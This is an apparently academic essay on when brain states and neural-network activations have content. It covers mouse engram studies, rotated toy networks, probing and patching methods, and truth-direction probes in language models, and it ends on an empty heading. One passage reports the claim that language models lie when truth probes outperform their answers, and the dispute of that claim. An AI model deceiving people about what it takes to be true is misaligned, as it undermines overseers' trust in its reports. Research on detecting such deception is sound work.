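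Freezing is a crude measure of what a mouse remembers. It shows that stimulating the cells brings back fear, but not how much the mouse recalls of the chamber. The researchers' label also records which cells were active, so it may have supplied information that the brain had lost. But the label can't explain why firing those cells leads to freezing. For that, the cells must have kept the right connections to the rest of the brain, and the blocking experiment indicates that recall depends on them.

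These findings are hard to reconcile with the claim that a state has content only while the animal can use it. For at least eight days the mice couldn't recall the danger in any ordinary way, yet something in their brains still connected a particular set of cells with fear. The light was the same whatever the mouse had learned, so it would be strange to say that the memory had no content until somebody switched the light on.

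These experiments don't show, however, that content can exist without any use. The philosopher Sarah Robins (2018) argues that they separate the engram from the process of retrieving it, a distinction that goes back to the biologist Richard Semon. In the mice with amnesia, the chamber's sights and smells don't activate the engram, but the engram still produces fear when its cells fire. The brain has kept the memory's consumers but lost the usual way of activating them, so this is content without access. The case resembles Tom's file after he has mislaid the key, not the digits that the cat typed.

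Millikan can easily allow for such cases. The mechanisms that form memories have long produced traces that later guided behaviour, so a new trace can have content under the same general rule even if its owner never retrieves it. In another experiment, in 2018, Axel Guskjolen and colleagues labelled cells in infant mice during learning. Mice normally forget what they learned at that age, but shining light on the labelled cells restored the memory as late as three months afterwards.

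The closest thing to Cummins's description may be a memory that is silent at first and later becomes usable without any help. In 2017 Takashi Kitamura, Tonegawa and colleagues found that when a mouse learns to fear a place, engram cells form immediately in its prefrontal cortex. Two days later, shining light on these cells made the mice freeze, but returning the mice to the place didn't reactivate the cells. About two weeks after learning, returning to the place did reactivate them, and by then the mice needed the cells to remember.

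For the first few days, then, these cells had a content that the mouse couldn't yet use by natural means. This refutes the claim that content requires a present ability to use it, but it doesn't refute teleosemantics, because brains have presumably been storing memories this way for a very long time, and earlier animals benefited when the cells matured. To refute teleosemantics, Cummins would need a kind of state that clearly has content, and not just information, even though no part of any brain has ever read a state of that kind.

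## When an activation vector represents something

Neuroscientists can record only a small sample of a brain's cells and can disturb them only crudely. In an artificial neural network, researchers can read every number, change any of them and run the network again on the same input. But complete access to these numbers isn't enough to determine what they represent. A network with just two numbers in its middle layer can show why.

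### A network turned through ninety degrees

Suppose network A takes in pictures and prints "cat" or "dog". Its encoder turns each picture into an activation vector of two numbers, with (1, 0) for a typical cat and (0, 1) for a typical dog. Its readout has a vector for each word, (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog". The score for a word is the dot product of the activation and the word's readout vector, which means multiplying them number by number and adding the results. The network prints the word with the higher score. A blurred photograph might produce the activation (0.9, 0.2):

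cat: (0.9 × 1) + (0.2 × 0) = 0.9

dog: (0.9 × 0) + (0.2 × 1) = 0.2

Now make network B by turning all of A's activations and readout vectors 90 degrees anticlockwise, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x). "Cat" is now (0, 1) and "dog" is (−1, 0). The blurred photograph produces (−0.2, 0.9):

cat: (−0.2 × 0) + (0.9 × 1) = 0.9

dog: (−0.2 × −1) + (0.9 × 0) = 0.2

The two networks give each picture the same scores, because rotating two vectors by the same angle leaves their dot product unchanged. Yet the vector (0, 1) corresponds to dogs in network A and to cats in network B.

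So a vector's coordinates don't determine its content. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* makes the related point that a single vector carries no information by itself, since information depends on how a state varies across inputs and on some way of decoding that variation.

The two networks have different encoders as well as different readouts, so the readout need not be what supplies the content. A follower of Fodor or Neander could say that (0, 1) means cat in B because cats cause it there. Joining A's encoder to B's readout separates the two answers. A picture of a dog now produces (0, 1), and the network prints "cat". If content comes from the encoder, the vector correctly represents a dog and the error is in the readout. If content comes from the readout, the vector misrepresents a dog as a cat. The example shows that content requires something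 besides the coordinates, but not that it requires downstream use.

Rotation preserves angles and distances. In both networks, the vectors for a typical cat and a typical dog are at right angles and about 1.41 apart. If a tiger produces (0.8, 0.6) in A, and so (−0.6, 0.8) in B, its vector is 0.63 from the cat vector and 0.89 from the dog vector in both networks. Anyone who hopes to find content in a network's geometry will therefore look at how its vectors are related.

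Such a turn doesn't work with some layers, because they apply a function to each number separately. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. If B had a ReLU before its readout, the dog's (−1, 0) would become (0, 0), and both words would score zero. But swapping the two coordinates in both the encoder and the readout would still leave the outputs unchanged, and (0, 1) would again go with dogs in one network and cats in the other.

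Rotation is also a practical tool. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes a network that learned to judge, given two pairs of objects, whether the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. One way to do this is to work out whether each pair matches and then compare the two answers. Researchers couldn't find any set of neurons that held these intermediate answers, but they found them after rotating the layer's coordinates.

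### Criteria for representation

Harding starts from the kind of explanation that researchers would like to give. Suppose the language model BERT wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and someone suggests that it took "waltzes" for a verb. To assess the suggestion, we need to know what it would be for BERT to represent a word as a verb. Harding proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property if

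1. it carries information about the property,
2. the system uses this information to perform its task, and
3. a particular activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, offers four conditions. A state R of a system represents a feature z if R carries information about z, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to z, and R plays a causal role in the mechanisms behind that behaviour. Both accounts measure information in the same way:

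I(R; z) = H(z) − H(z | R)

H(z) is the uncertainty about z before anyone looks at R, and H(z | R) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. If cats and dogs are equally common, the uncertainty about which one a picture shows is 1 bit. A state that always determines which animal the picture shows carries 1 bit of information, while one that always leaves a 10% chance of the other animal carries about 0.53 bits, because about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain.

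Information in this sense is easy to preserve. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues point out in *Conditional probing* (2021) that giving every sentence its own serial number would preserve as much information about grammar as BERT's vectors do.

Yetman's other conditions are meant to exclude such cases. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and also about which ink the printer had in stock. Its owner uses the information about the streets to find the way but doesn't use the information about the ink, so on Yetman's account the map represents only the streets. The owner must also use the map in a way that fits its content, so mopping up milk with it wouldn't count.

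Harding ties representation to a particular task, whereas Yetman wants it to explain behaviour across many tasks, just as owning a map of Toronto explains how someone can get from any part of the city to any other. Their larger disagreement is about error. Harding includes misrepresentation because we want to explain a network's failures as well as its successes. Yetman replies that a representation's accuracy or inaccuracy doesn't by itself explain success or failure. A driver who always holds an accurate map the wrong way round will get lost, while a driver whose map is right only about the highways will do very well by staying on them.

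These examples show that success and failure depend on how a system uses a representation, but not that a state could represent something without being able to misrepresent it. The map with the bad side streets does misrepresent Toronto. Dropping the requirement that misrepresentation be possible also brings back the disjunction problem. Suppose that in network A foxes produce (0, 1) just as dogs do, and the network prints "dog" for both. The vector carries information about whether the animal is a dog, but it carries more about whether it is a dog or a fox, and the network's behaviour depends just as robustly on that. Unless something makes it an error to produce (0, 1) for a fox, Yetman's conditions seem to allow both "dog" and "dog or fox" as the vector's content.

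It is hard to say what makes a network's answer an error. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* considers a network that correctly judges whether two objects match, except for one pair that it treats as matching when it doesn't. This network perfectly carries out a slightly different computation, in which that pair counts as a match. To call its answer a mistake, we have to prefer the simpler description, even though it fits the network less well. The paper suggests that this preference could be justified if the larger system tends to correct such answers, as in Buckner's theory, or if simpler descriptions lead to better predictions.

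A state must do more to count as a belief than to represent a word as a verb. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives four requirements for a belief-like state in a language model, and a state can meet each to a greater or lesser degree. It should be accurate about things the model can be expected to know. It should be coherent, so that it treats "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" as both true or both false. It should be uniform, so that the same decoding method works for cities and for numbers. The model should also use it as a belief. For example, if researchers push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, the model might start recommending a newspaper for a walk in the rain.

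Herrmann and Levinstein don't list misrepresentation separately, because anything that marks sentences as true or false can mark one wrongly. They admit that they require uniformity partly to help researchers. They allow that a model that kept track of truth differently for every subject would have beliefs in some sense, though nobody could decode them systematically. Uniformity therefore seems to be a condition on when it is useful to attribute beliefs, and a model might have beliefs without meeting it.

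| | Harding | Yetman | Herrmann and Levinstein (belief) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries information | Required | Required | Required, as accuracy |
| Affects what the system does | Required, for a given task | Required, for robust behaviour | Required, in the way a belief would |
| Could be wrong | Required | Not required | Follows from representing truth |
| Coherent across related sentences | Not required | Not required | Required |
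| Same code for different subjects | Not required | Not required | Required |
| Status of the conditions | Building blocks for a theory | Jointly sufficient | Matters of degree |

Yetman treats the four conditions as sufficient only, and doubts that anyone can fully analyze the concept of representation. Harding also declines to call the three criteria necessary and sufficient, except as a rough guide for experimenters. A vector that passes these tests therefore has a good claim to represent something, but one that fails them might still represent something. The claim that a vector has content *only if* altering it changes later processing in a fitting way needs support from a theory of content, such as Shea's or Millikan's.

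### Reading a network and changing it

Researchers usually look for information with a probe. For example, to find out whether the first layer of a translation model registers the language of its input, they record the layer's activations for many English and French sentences. They train the probe to label some of these by language, then test it on the rest. If it does well, the information is there, but a poor result doesn't rule that out, because a different probe might have succeeded.

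But a powerful probe can succeed by doing work that the network itself doesn't do. Hewitt and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a family of probes V:

I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R)

Here Y is the property, and H_V is the uncertainty that remains when the best predictor in V guesses Y. If V contains every possible function, the result is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear probes, which add up weighted activations, information counts only when the network stores it in a form that is simple to read. Harding similarly prefers small, linear probes to approximate how later layers might read a vector.

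Even a simple probe may learn the answers itself. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks to check for this. They gave each word a random label, so that "dog" might always be type 7, and trained probes to predict the labels. The network can't have represented labels made up afterwards, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised which word has which label. A trustworthy probe does much better on real parts of speech than on random labels.

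In 2021 Abhilasha Ravichander, Yonatan Belinkov and Eduard Hovy showed that probes can also find information a network doesn't need for its task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using examples in which a grammatical property such as tense was always the same. The property couldn't help with the task, but probes could still recover it from the networks. Much of the information came from the ready-made word vectors the networks started with.

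If present use is necessary for content, those networks didn't represent tense. A teleosemanticist might disagree, because the word vectors came from earlier training to predict text, where tense does matter. The vectors could have kept their content from that training even though the new network ignored it, much as a silent engram keeps the memory of a shock. So to show that a network doesn't represent some information, we need to know how the information got there as well as whether the network now uses it.

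Researchers test for use by changing the activations. One way is to erase the information. In network A, the typical cat and dog differ along the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Moving both to the midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), gives each word a score of 0.5, so the network can no longer tell them apart. Larger networks may spread a distinction over many directions. A method from 2020 trains a linear probe, removes the direction the probe uses, and repeats until linear probes fail. In 2021 Yanai Elazar, Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues used this method on BERT and found that how well a probe could recover a property did not indicate how much erasing that property worsened BERT's predictions.

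Erasing one kind of information may damage another. Harding gives the example "The man with the children ___ at us", where BERT should prefer "waves" to "wave". It might do so by representing which nouns are singular and how the sentence is structured. If researchers try to erase the information about which nouns are singular but also damage the information about structure, they can't tell which loss caused a wrong answer. Harding therefore requires probes for the other property to work about as well after the intervention as before.

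Patching is more specific. Researchers run the network on one input, replace part of its activation with the corresponding part from another input, and check whether the output changes to match. Giving network A the dog's vector while it processes a cat makes it print "dog". Researchers can also edit the vector directly. If they change a language model's representation of "People" from plural to singular, the model should become more likely to continue with "is".

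The best-known early success is Othello-GPT, a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2023 on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They gave it no information about the board or the rules. Even when they left a quarter of the possible games out of its training, 99.98% of its moves were legal. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that a linear probe could use the activations to classify each square as empty, "mine" or "yours". When they edited the activations to flip a square from "yours" to "mine", the network predicted moves that suited the altered board. Yetman thinks this satisfies all four conditions.

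But an intervention may work by a route that the network never normally uses. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Nanda gave a simple illustration in 2023. A network receives a number x, has the hidden activation (x, 0, x), and calculates its output as

(0 × first number) + (2 × second number) + (1 × third number) = x

The first number carries information about x but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. The third alone determines the output when the network runs normally. Running the network with x = 1 gives (1, 0, 1). If we then patch in the activation for x = 3, but only along the diagonal between the first two coordinates, the activation becomes (2, 1, 1) and the output is 0 + 2 + 1 = 3, exactly as if x had been 3. The patch changes the output by making the second number nonzero, which never happens normally, so the result doesn't show that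 the network uses the diagonal to represent x. We can detect this here because patching the first or second number separately has no effect. In a large network, it is much harder to know how to divide a direction into parts.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that, by this definition, some good explanations would count as illusions. But the example does show that patching a direction can change the output in the right way even when the network doesn't ordinarily use that direction. A similar worry applies when researchers force an activation far outside its usual range. Yetman describes an experiment in which researchers set Claude 3 Sonnet's "Golden Gate Bridge" feature to ten times its original value, and the model began to say it was the bridge. This is good evidence that the feature is connected with talk about the bridge, but weaker evidence about what the feature does at ordinary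 strength.

The absence of an effect can also mislead, because another part of the network may perform the same function. Researchers can look for such a backup by disabling parts separately and together.

Some of the best recent evidence combines several of these tests. In 2025 Wes Gurnee, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text of a fixed width. The model receives words and fragments of words, so it has to compute how many characters are already on the line. They found that the activations for different counts lie along a curve, with similar counts close together. Attention heads, which compare one position in the text with another, twist these curves in a way that reveals how much room is left. Interventions on the activations confirmed this account, and certain strings of characters caused errors in the model's estimate of where the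 line should end.

This is a strong case of representation by any of the standards. The vectors carry information about the count, the model uses that information to break lines, and it can get the count wrong. Ordinary text produced these errors without any edits to the activations.

### Content from geometry

The structure of the character-count curve matches the order of the numbers. Perhaps such relations between vectors can determine what the vectors represent, independently of later processing.

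The most striking evidence for this comes from a 2025 study by Rishi Jha, Collin Zhang and colleagues. They worked with embeddings, which are vectors that summarise whole pieces of text. They had embeddings from two models, but no pairs known to come from the same text. They trained a translator to turn the first model's vectors into ones that would fit in among the second's, while preserving the relations among the original vectors. The translated vectors were very similar to the second model's own vectors for the same texts, even when the models had different designs and training data. The researchers could then recover information about the original documents without access to the model that produced the embeddings.

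The cat, dog and tiger are a small example of how this is possible. The three distances between them, 0.63, 0.89 and 1.41, are all different, so only one way of matching the three points in network A with the three in network B preserves the distances. That matching pairs each animal with itself, and we can find it without looking at either network's readout.

However, matching two sets of vectors doesn't reveal what either set is about. The researchers needed to know how to interpret the second model's embeddings to learn anything about the documents. The two models also learned from texts written by people who live in the same world, which may explain why their embeddings have similar shapes. And embeddings of this kind do have a downstream use, since search engines compare them to find documents on similar subjects. People therefore designed these vectors to have the distances that made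 translation possible.

The distances between a network's activations can even change while its behavior stays the same. If we double the second number in every activation of network A and halve the second number in each readout vector, the scores stay the same because the doubling and halving cancel out. But the tiger moves from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.8, 1.2), and the dog moves from (0, 1) to (0, 2). The tiger, which used to be nearer the cat, is now 1.13 from the dog and 1.22 from the cat. If distance by itself represented likeness, the network would now represent tigers as more like dogs than cats, although it treats every picture exactly as before.

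This supports a claim by the philosopher Fintan Mallory, who argues in *Representation in LLMs*, much as Shea does, that relations between vectors represent relations between things only if the network has an operation that exploits them. Attention is one such operation. For each word in a text, an attention head calculates dot products between that word's vector and those of the surrounding words, and uses the results to set how much each contributes to the word's new vector. This is how "bank" can get different vectors in sentences about rivers and about money. A recurrent network, by contrast, processes a text word by word and compresses it into a single vector. It has no operation that compares the words' vectors with one another, so on Mallory's view the distances between them don't represent anything, even if they match something in the world.

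An attention head applies a learned transformation to vectors before comparing them, so the relation it uses may not be the plain distance that a researcher would measure. Different heads may also use different relations between the same vectors. To know what the geometry represents, a researcher must find out which of these relations affect what the model does.

Mallory distinguishes structural representation of this kind from analogue representation, in which the vehicle merely varies in step with what it represents. Corey Maley's *Structural Representation is Analog Representation* (2026) rejects the distinction and argues that a thermometer and a map work the same way. A taller column of liquid stands for a higher temperature, and a point further left on the map stands for a place further west. The map just has more dimensions. Mallory answers that adding dimensions makes no difference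 unless some operation is sensitive to them.

Mallory does accept another of Maley's points, that a vehicle doesn't have to correspond one to one with what it represents. If a thermometer moves only in whole degrees, many temperatures share each height, but it still represents temperature. Conversely, a network may well have several vectors for the same content, and Mallory sees no reason to rule that out.

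The two philosophers are closer on the question of use than their dispute suggests, since neither thinks that geometry alone is enough for representation. Maley sets aside what makes something a representation, and says that matching structures only provide candidates. A statue of Nikola Tesla in Maley's office presumably warms and cools with the surrounding air, but it doesn't represent the temperature. For language models, Maley recommends checking what effects a candidate has downstream.

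### Vectors and printed words

A vector might pass all these tests and still represent only text. A "dog" vector in a language model could represent dogs, or only the contexts in which the word "dog" tends to appear. Williams (2025) discusses this problem in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, for models whose inputs, outputs and training data are all text. If structure gives a state content by explaining success at a task, it is hard to see how a task with only text as input and output could give the state content about dogs.

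Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, think a language model's internal states can represent things in the world. On their view, a state represents something if it carries information about that thing and if evolution, learning or training selected the state for carrying that information. Text carries information about dogs because people who have met dogs wrote it. Developers also train chatbots to give accurate answers, and the accuracy of an answer about dogs depends on dogs. So if an internal state survives this training because it helps the model give such answers, it can represent dogs. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that learning to predict text may sometimes be enough, as when a network learns to track a game board from lists of moves.

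On this view, whether a model with a camera represents anything beyond the images it receives depends on whether training selected its states for information about such things. The camera alone isn't enough, because the model might represent only patterns of pixels. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2024) argues more broadly that language models meet key conditions of informational, causal, structural and teleosemantic theories of representation.

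If training history matters, it can also help determine what the vector represents in the network that joins A's encoder to B's readout. Suppose A's encoder learned to produce (0, 1) for dogs while it was connected to A's readout. The vector then acquired its content during that training and keeps it after the switch, so B's readout misreads it. Downstream use helped give the vector its content, but that was use by A's readout, before the switch.

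The words a model prints may get their meaning more easily than its activation vectors do. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, argues that the words can be meaningful even if nothing inside the model meets the conditions for mental content. English speakers have an established use for "dog", and new uses of the word can depend on that practice. Grindrod draws partly on Gareth Evans's account of names, in which some people keep a name connected with its bearer through their dealings with that person, while others just pick the name up. Someone who overhears people talking about Ada at a party can ask who Ada is, and the question is about Ada. A language model can use the name in the same way, though on this account it can't help keep the name connected with her.

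No such practice exists for the vector (0, 1). Researchers may agree to call a certain direction "the Golden Gate Bridge feature", but that is a convention about their label, and the network worked the same way before they chose it. When network B prints "cat", the word means cat because of how English speakers use it, but their use doesn't settle what the vector means.

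## Truth and unspoken content inside language models

A language model can process a sentence without asserting it. If Mia types "The city of Zagreb is in Japan", the model computes activation vectors for her words before it outputs anything. Some of these vectors may have content that is accurate or inaccurate. One might inaccurately represent Zagreb as being in Japan, much as the same words would in an "if" clause that nobody asserts. Another might accurately mark Mia's sentence as false.

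Researchers have mostly looked for states of the second sort. They try to find a truth direction, a direction in activation space along which a model's states for true statements separate from its states for false ones.

### Early probes and the word "not"

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained small neural networks, called probes, to recognise true statements from the activations of OPT 6.7b, a language model from Facebook. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tried the method on a larger model, LLaMA 30b. They trained each probe on statements about several subjects and tested it on statements about another. Probes tested on scientific facts were right 81% to 83% of the time.

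Levinstein and Herrmann then negated the statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes' accuracy dropped to 37% to 41%, worse than guessing. Even after Levinstein and Herrmann added the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training set, the probes classified only 53% to 60% of the negated facts correctly.

The probes had probably learned to detect something that usually accompanies truth. For example, "earth", "orbit" and "sun" often appear together, whether or not the sentence contains "not". A probe that responded to such associations would do well on positive statements and badly on negated ones.

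Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used simpler statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. They worked with two versions of LLaMA that have 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. One of their methods finds a direction by subtracting averages:

θ = (average activation for true statements) − (average activation for false statements).

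True and false statements about cities separated clearly, and so did their negations, but the two directions were roughly at right angles. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model represents both truth and some other feature, such as the association between a city and a country. Suppose truth has the direction (1, 1) and association has the direction (−1, 1). In positive statements the two features go together, and in negated statements they are opposed, so the activations are

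true positive statements: (1, 1) + (−1, 1) = (0, 2)

true negated statements: (1, 1) − (−1, 1) = (2, 0)

True statements are at (0, 2) if positive and (2, 0) if negated, and false statements are at the opposite points, (0, −2) and (−2, 0). A probe trained only on positive statements uses only the second number, which is zero for every negated statement, so it can't separate true negated statements from false ones. Training on both kinds gives the direction (2, 2), which points the same way as truth and classifies all four groups correctly.

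The experiments fit this explanation, because probes worked better on new subjects when trained on both statements and their opposites. Probes trained only on comparisons of numbers also classified at least 92% of the Spanish translations correctly. Probes trained to distinguish likely from unlikely text did much worse, so the direction isn't just a measure of how predictable a sentence is.

When Marks and Tegmark shifted a small group of activations along these directions, the models treated false statements in their prompts as true, and true ones as false. The models had only read these statements, so this is evidence of downstream use without assertion. However, the researchers could observe that use only through the models' later output.

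### Three things a probe might have found

A successful probe might be detecting whether a sentence is true, whether the model takes it to be true, or whether people would call it true. For "Paris is in France", the answer to all three is yes. If a model learned from a lot of text repeating that bats are blind, it may take "Bats are blind" to be true, and many people would call it true, but the sentence is false. "The number of trees in Canada is odd" is either true or false, but presumably neither people nor models have any view about which.

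Researchers supply the labels for training a probe, so the probe learns to predict what researchers call true. It may rely on information that the model uses differently or not at all. If the probe also works on new subjects, it is less likely to be relying on a superficial cue, but this doesn't show whether or how the model uses that information. Marks and Tegmark's interventions are better evidence about what the model takes to be true, because they test whether the information affects what the model does, as Herrmann and Levinstein require of a belief.

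Earlier researchers found that probes were often more accurate than the models' own answers, and some concluded that the models were lying. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) questioned this explanation in *Cognitive Dissonance*. A probe may have learned from its labels to combine information that the model never combines. In that case, the probe gets the right answer even though the model never took the sentence to be true, so the model is not lying.

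### True, false and neither

A probe with two labels has no place for a sentence about which the model has no information. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, therefore added a third label. If K is the information a model retains from training, they classify a statement S as

- true if P(S | K) reaches a certain threshold,
- false if P(not S | K) reaches a threshold, and
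- neither if both probabilities are too low.

These labels depend on what information the model has, so they can differ from the sentence's actual truth value. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but it should count as "neither" for a model if Bissau never appeared in its training data.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad assembled more than 22,000 statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. They invented names for the third category, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", because no model could have learned anything about such places. They tested 16 openly available models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters.

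Earlier probes usually used the activation for the last token, often a full stop. The new probe examines every token, because "The city of Riga is in Latvia" isn't true or false until the word "Latvia". It combines three linear classifiers, one for each label, and a calibration step lets it return several labels or none when the evidence is poor. The earlier probes often confidently classified statements about invented places as true or false, even with a similar calibration step. The new one made fewer such mistakes and worked better on subjects outside its training. Asking the models directly was also unreliable, because they tended to overuse one answer. Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, for example, answered "false" too often.

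The results suggest that truth and falsehood are not opposite ends of a single line. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad calculated how many independent dimensions their probe's "true" and "false" directions effectively span. Opposite directions would give 1, the maximum is 2, and the probe's directions gave 1.93. Some of this is due to the third label, for invented statements. If true, false and invented statements formed the corners of an equilateral triangle, the best directions for separating each group from the other two would be 120 degrees apart. But if invented statements lay halfway along a line from false to true, no linear classifier could separate them from both the true and the false statements.

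To test whether the directions affect the output, the researchers gave the models incomplete statements such as "The city of Riga is in". They shifted the last activation along each direction and compared how much this changed the probability of the correct ending, "Latvia", and of a random ending of the same length. On a standardised scale, the difference was 0.44 for the new probe's direction and 0.16 for the simple difference of averages. A two-dimensional method from 2024 scored 0.41 but was much worse at recognising true statements about new subjects. A direction can therefore push a model towards correct words without reliably indicating which statements the model represents as true.

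The third label brings the research closer to what a model takes to be true, as opposed to what is true. However, the statements with that label all contain invented names, so the probe may have learned to recognise unfamiliar names. The label also can't settle the dispute about sentences that refer to things that don't exist. If no city is called Staakess, Russell could call the statement about it false, while Strawson would say it is neither true nor false, and the model would lack information on both views.

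### Changing what counts as true

In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) used the same models, subjects and type of probe, but added fictional statements such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". They trained the probe to separate true statements from everything else, then changed the labels, for example by counting statements with invented names as true, and retrained it. They measured how often this changed the probe's classification of statements that really are true.

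| Also counted as true | Cities | Medicines | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements with invented names | 4.8% | 12.2% | 40.6% |
| Fictional statements | 1.1% | 1.3% | 8.2% |
| Random vectors | 2.8% | 4.2% | 7.3% |

When statements with invented words counted as true, the probe stopped classifying almost a third of the genuine definitions as true. Counting fictional statements as true had a much smaller effect, apparently because the models' activations for them are so distinctive. For statements about cities, the average distance from true statements was 0.40 for false ones, 0.58 for those with invented names, and 2.28 for fictional ones. Bikini Bottom, for example, presumably appeared many times in the models' training data, in text about a cartoon.

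The models stayed the same throughout, so these figures measure only how the probe's boundary moves when researchers group the statements differently. Large movements are compatible with a clear distinction between true and false in the model, although Dies and colleagues take them as a sign that the distinction is fragile. Suppose a model placed true statements at 1 on a line, false ones at 0 and invented ones at −1. A boundary at 0.5 would separate true from false perfectly, but no single boundary could put true and invented statements on one side and false ones on the other. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, so they needn't be arranged like this. The experiment is more informative about how much a truth direction depends on what people have decided to call true.

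### Layers, instructions and difficult sentences

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, April 2026) reports on probes trained at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models. The paper measures a probe's success by the chance that it gives a random true statement a higher score than a random false one. That chance is 1 for a perfect probe, 0.5 for guessing, and 0 for a probe that scores every false statement above every true one.

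Their main results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. By layer 8, probes trained on statements like "The city of Boston is in the United States" were almost perfect on other statements of that kind. But between layers 4 and 10, the same probes scored close to 0 on negated statements. In the middle layers, they worked on both. Poulis and colleagues conclude that early layers mix truth with whether a sentence is positive or negative, and that the model separates the two later. This may explain some of the disagreement between earlier studies, but it doesn't fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's results, because their probes failed on negations even with activations from near the end of a 60-layer model.

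Probes also did worse on harder sentences. One test used claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." Probes were almost perfect on lists of two cities but did worse once there were three. On lists of five, a probe trained on such lists scored only about 0.75, and one trained on pairs of cities scored about 0.6. Similarly, in arithmetic, a probe trained on sums with two operations scored about 0.65 on sums with three.

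The claim about five cities is as true as "Munich is in Germany", so these directions don't track truth in general. They may track what the model has retrieved or computed, which would bring them closer to what the model takes to be true. But a low score could mean either that the model hasn't computed the answer or that it stores the answer in a form a linear probe can't find. Poulis and colleagues leave it to future research to compare the probes with the models' own performance.

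They also varied the task. Models received either the statement alone or the statement with "Is the following correct?" before it and "Answer:" after it. Probes could recognise simple truths in both conditions, so the relevant information is present even when the prompt doesn't ask whether the statement is true. But the directions in the two conditions had little in common, while those for differently worded questions were very similar. With a question in the prompt, probes trained on arithmetic also worked almost perfectly on simple statements about cities.

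One possible explanation is that the activation after "Answer:" partly encodes the reply the model is about to give. "Yes" is the right reply to both a true sum and a true statement about a city, so a probe that detected this reply would transfer easily between them. If so, the direction found with a question partly reflects a coming assertion, and the direction found without a question is better evidence about what a model represents when it asserts nothing. That direction has problems too, since *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that neighbouring sentences affect truth probes even when they should make no difference.

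### Looking for beliefs in behaviour

Another way to find out what a model takes to be true is to look at its choices instead of its activations. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested whether a single degree of belief could explain a model's answers to many different questions. The models had to judge whether a patient had kidney disease, whether a player in a game was secretly the werewolf, and which version of a social science experiment would give the higher average result, with 500 cases for each task.

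For each case, Smolin and Wilder put 16 questions to the model separately. Three asked how probable something was, and 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to order a test or accept a bet. If z is the model's degree of belief, they assume that the chance of a "yes" to a decision follows the rule

logit P(yes | z) = a + b × logit(z),

where logit(z) = log(z / (1 − z)) and b is positive. A stronger belief therefore always makes "yes" more likely, and a and b determine how strong it must be before "yes" becomes the more likely answer. For example, a bet that wins two points or loses one is worth taking if the chance of winning is above 1/3. Since logit(1/3) is about −0.69, a model that followed this policy would have a/b ≈ 0.69.

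Smolin and Wilder inferred z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly. Weaker models were less consistent, and some acted only at a higher probability when the same decision was presented as a bet. For the best models, asking for a probability gave more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

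These results bear directly on what a model takes to be true, at least for philosophers who think that having a belief consists in acting as the belief predicts. They also show that a belief can appear in a model's output without the model asserting it. If a model recommends a kidney test without stating that the patient is ill, the recommendation is still evidence of how likely the model takes the illness to be. The experiment doesn't identify any vector that carries the belief, and it couldn't detect a belief that had no effect on any output.

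Smolin and Wilder also had two models reason about the same case several times before giving probabilities. On average, about half the variation in the probabilities came from differences in the reasoning. What a model takes to be true can therefore depend on the text it has just produced as well as on its training.

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, tried to connect probes with behaviour. They argue that two beliefs can look equally strong although one is more fragile. A model might give equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also consider it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. To measure fragility, they gave 12 models conditional statements of the form "Given x, P", which assert neither x nor P. Here P is a statement that the probe classifies as true, and x is any other that it doesn't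 classify as false. The stability of P is

(number of x's for which P stays above the belief threshold) / (number of x's tried).

The typical stability was 0.88 for cities, 0.74 for definitions and 0.71 for medicines. The researchers then challenged the models repeatedly in conversation. Among beliefs that the probe rated as equally strong, the less stable ones shifted more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject.

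This is better evidence than accuracy alone that a probe has found something like belief, because the readings help predict what the models do later. But it is still a correlation, and different models tended to be unusually stable or unstable about the same statements, so the cause may lie partly in the statements or in how the researchers measured stability.

### A sentence about the probe

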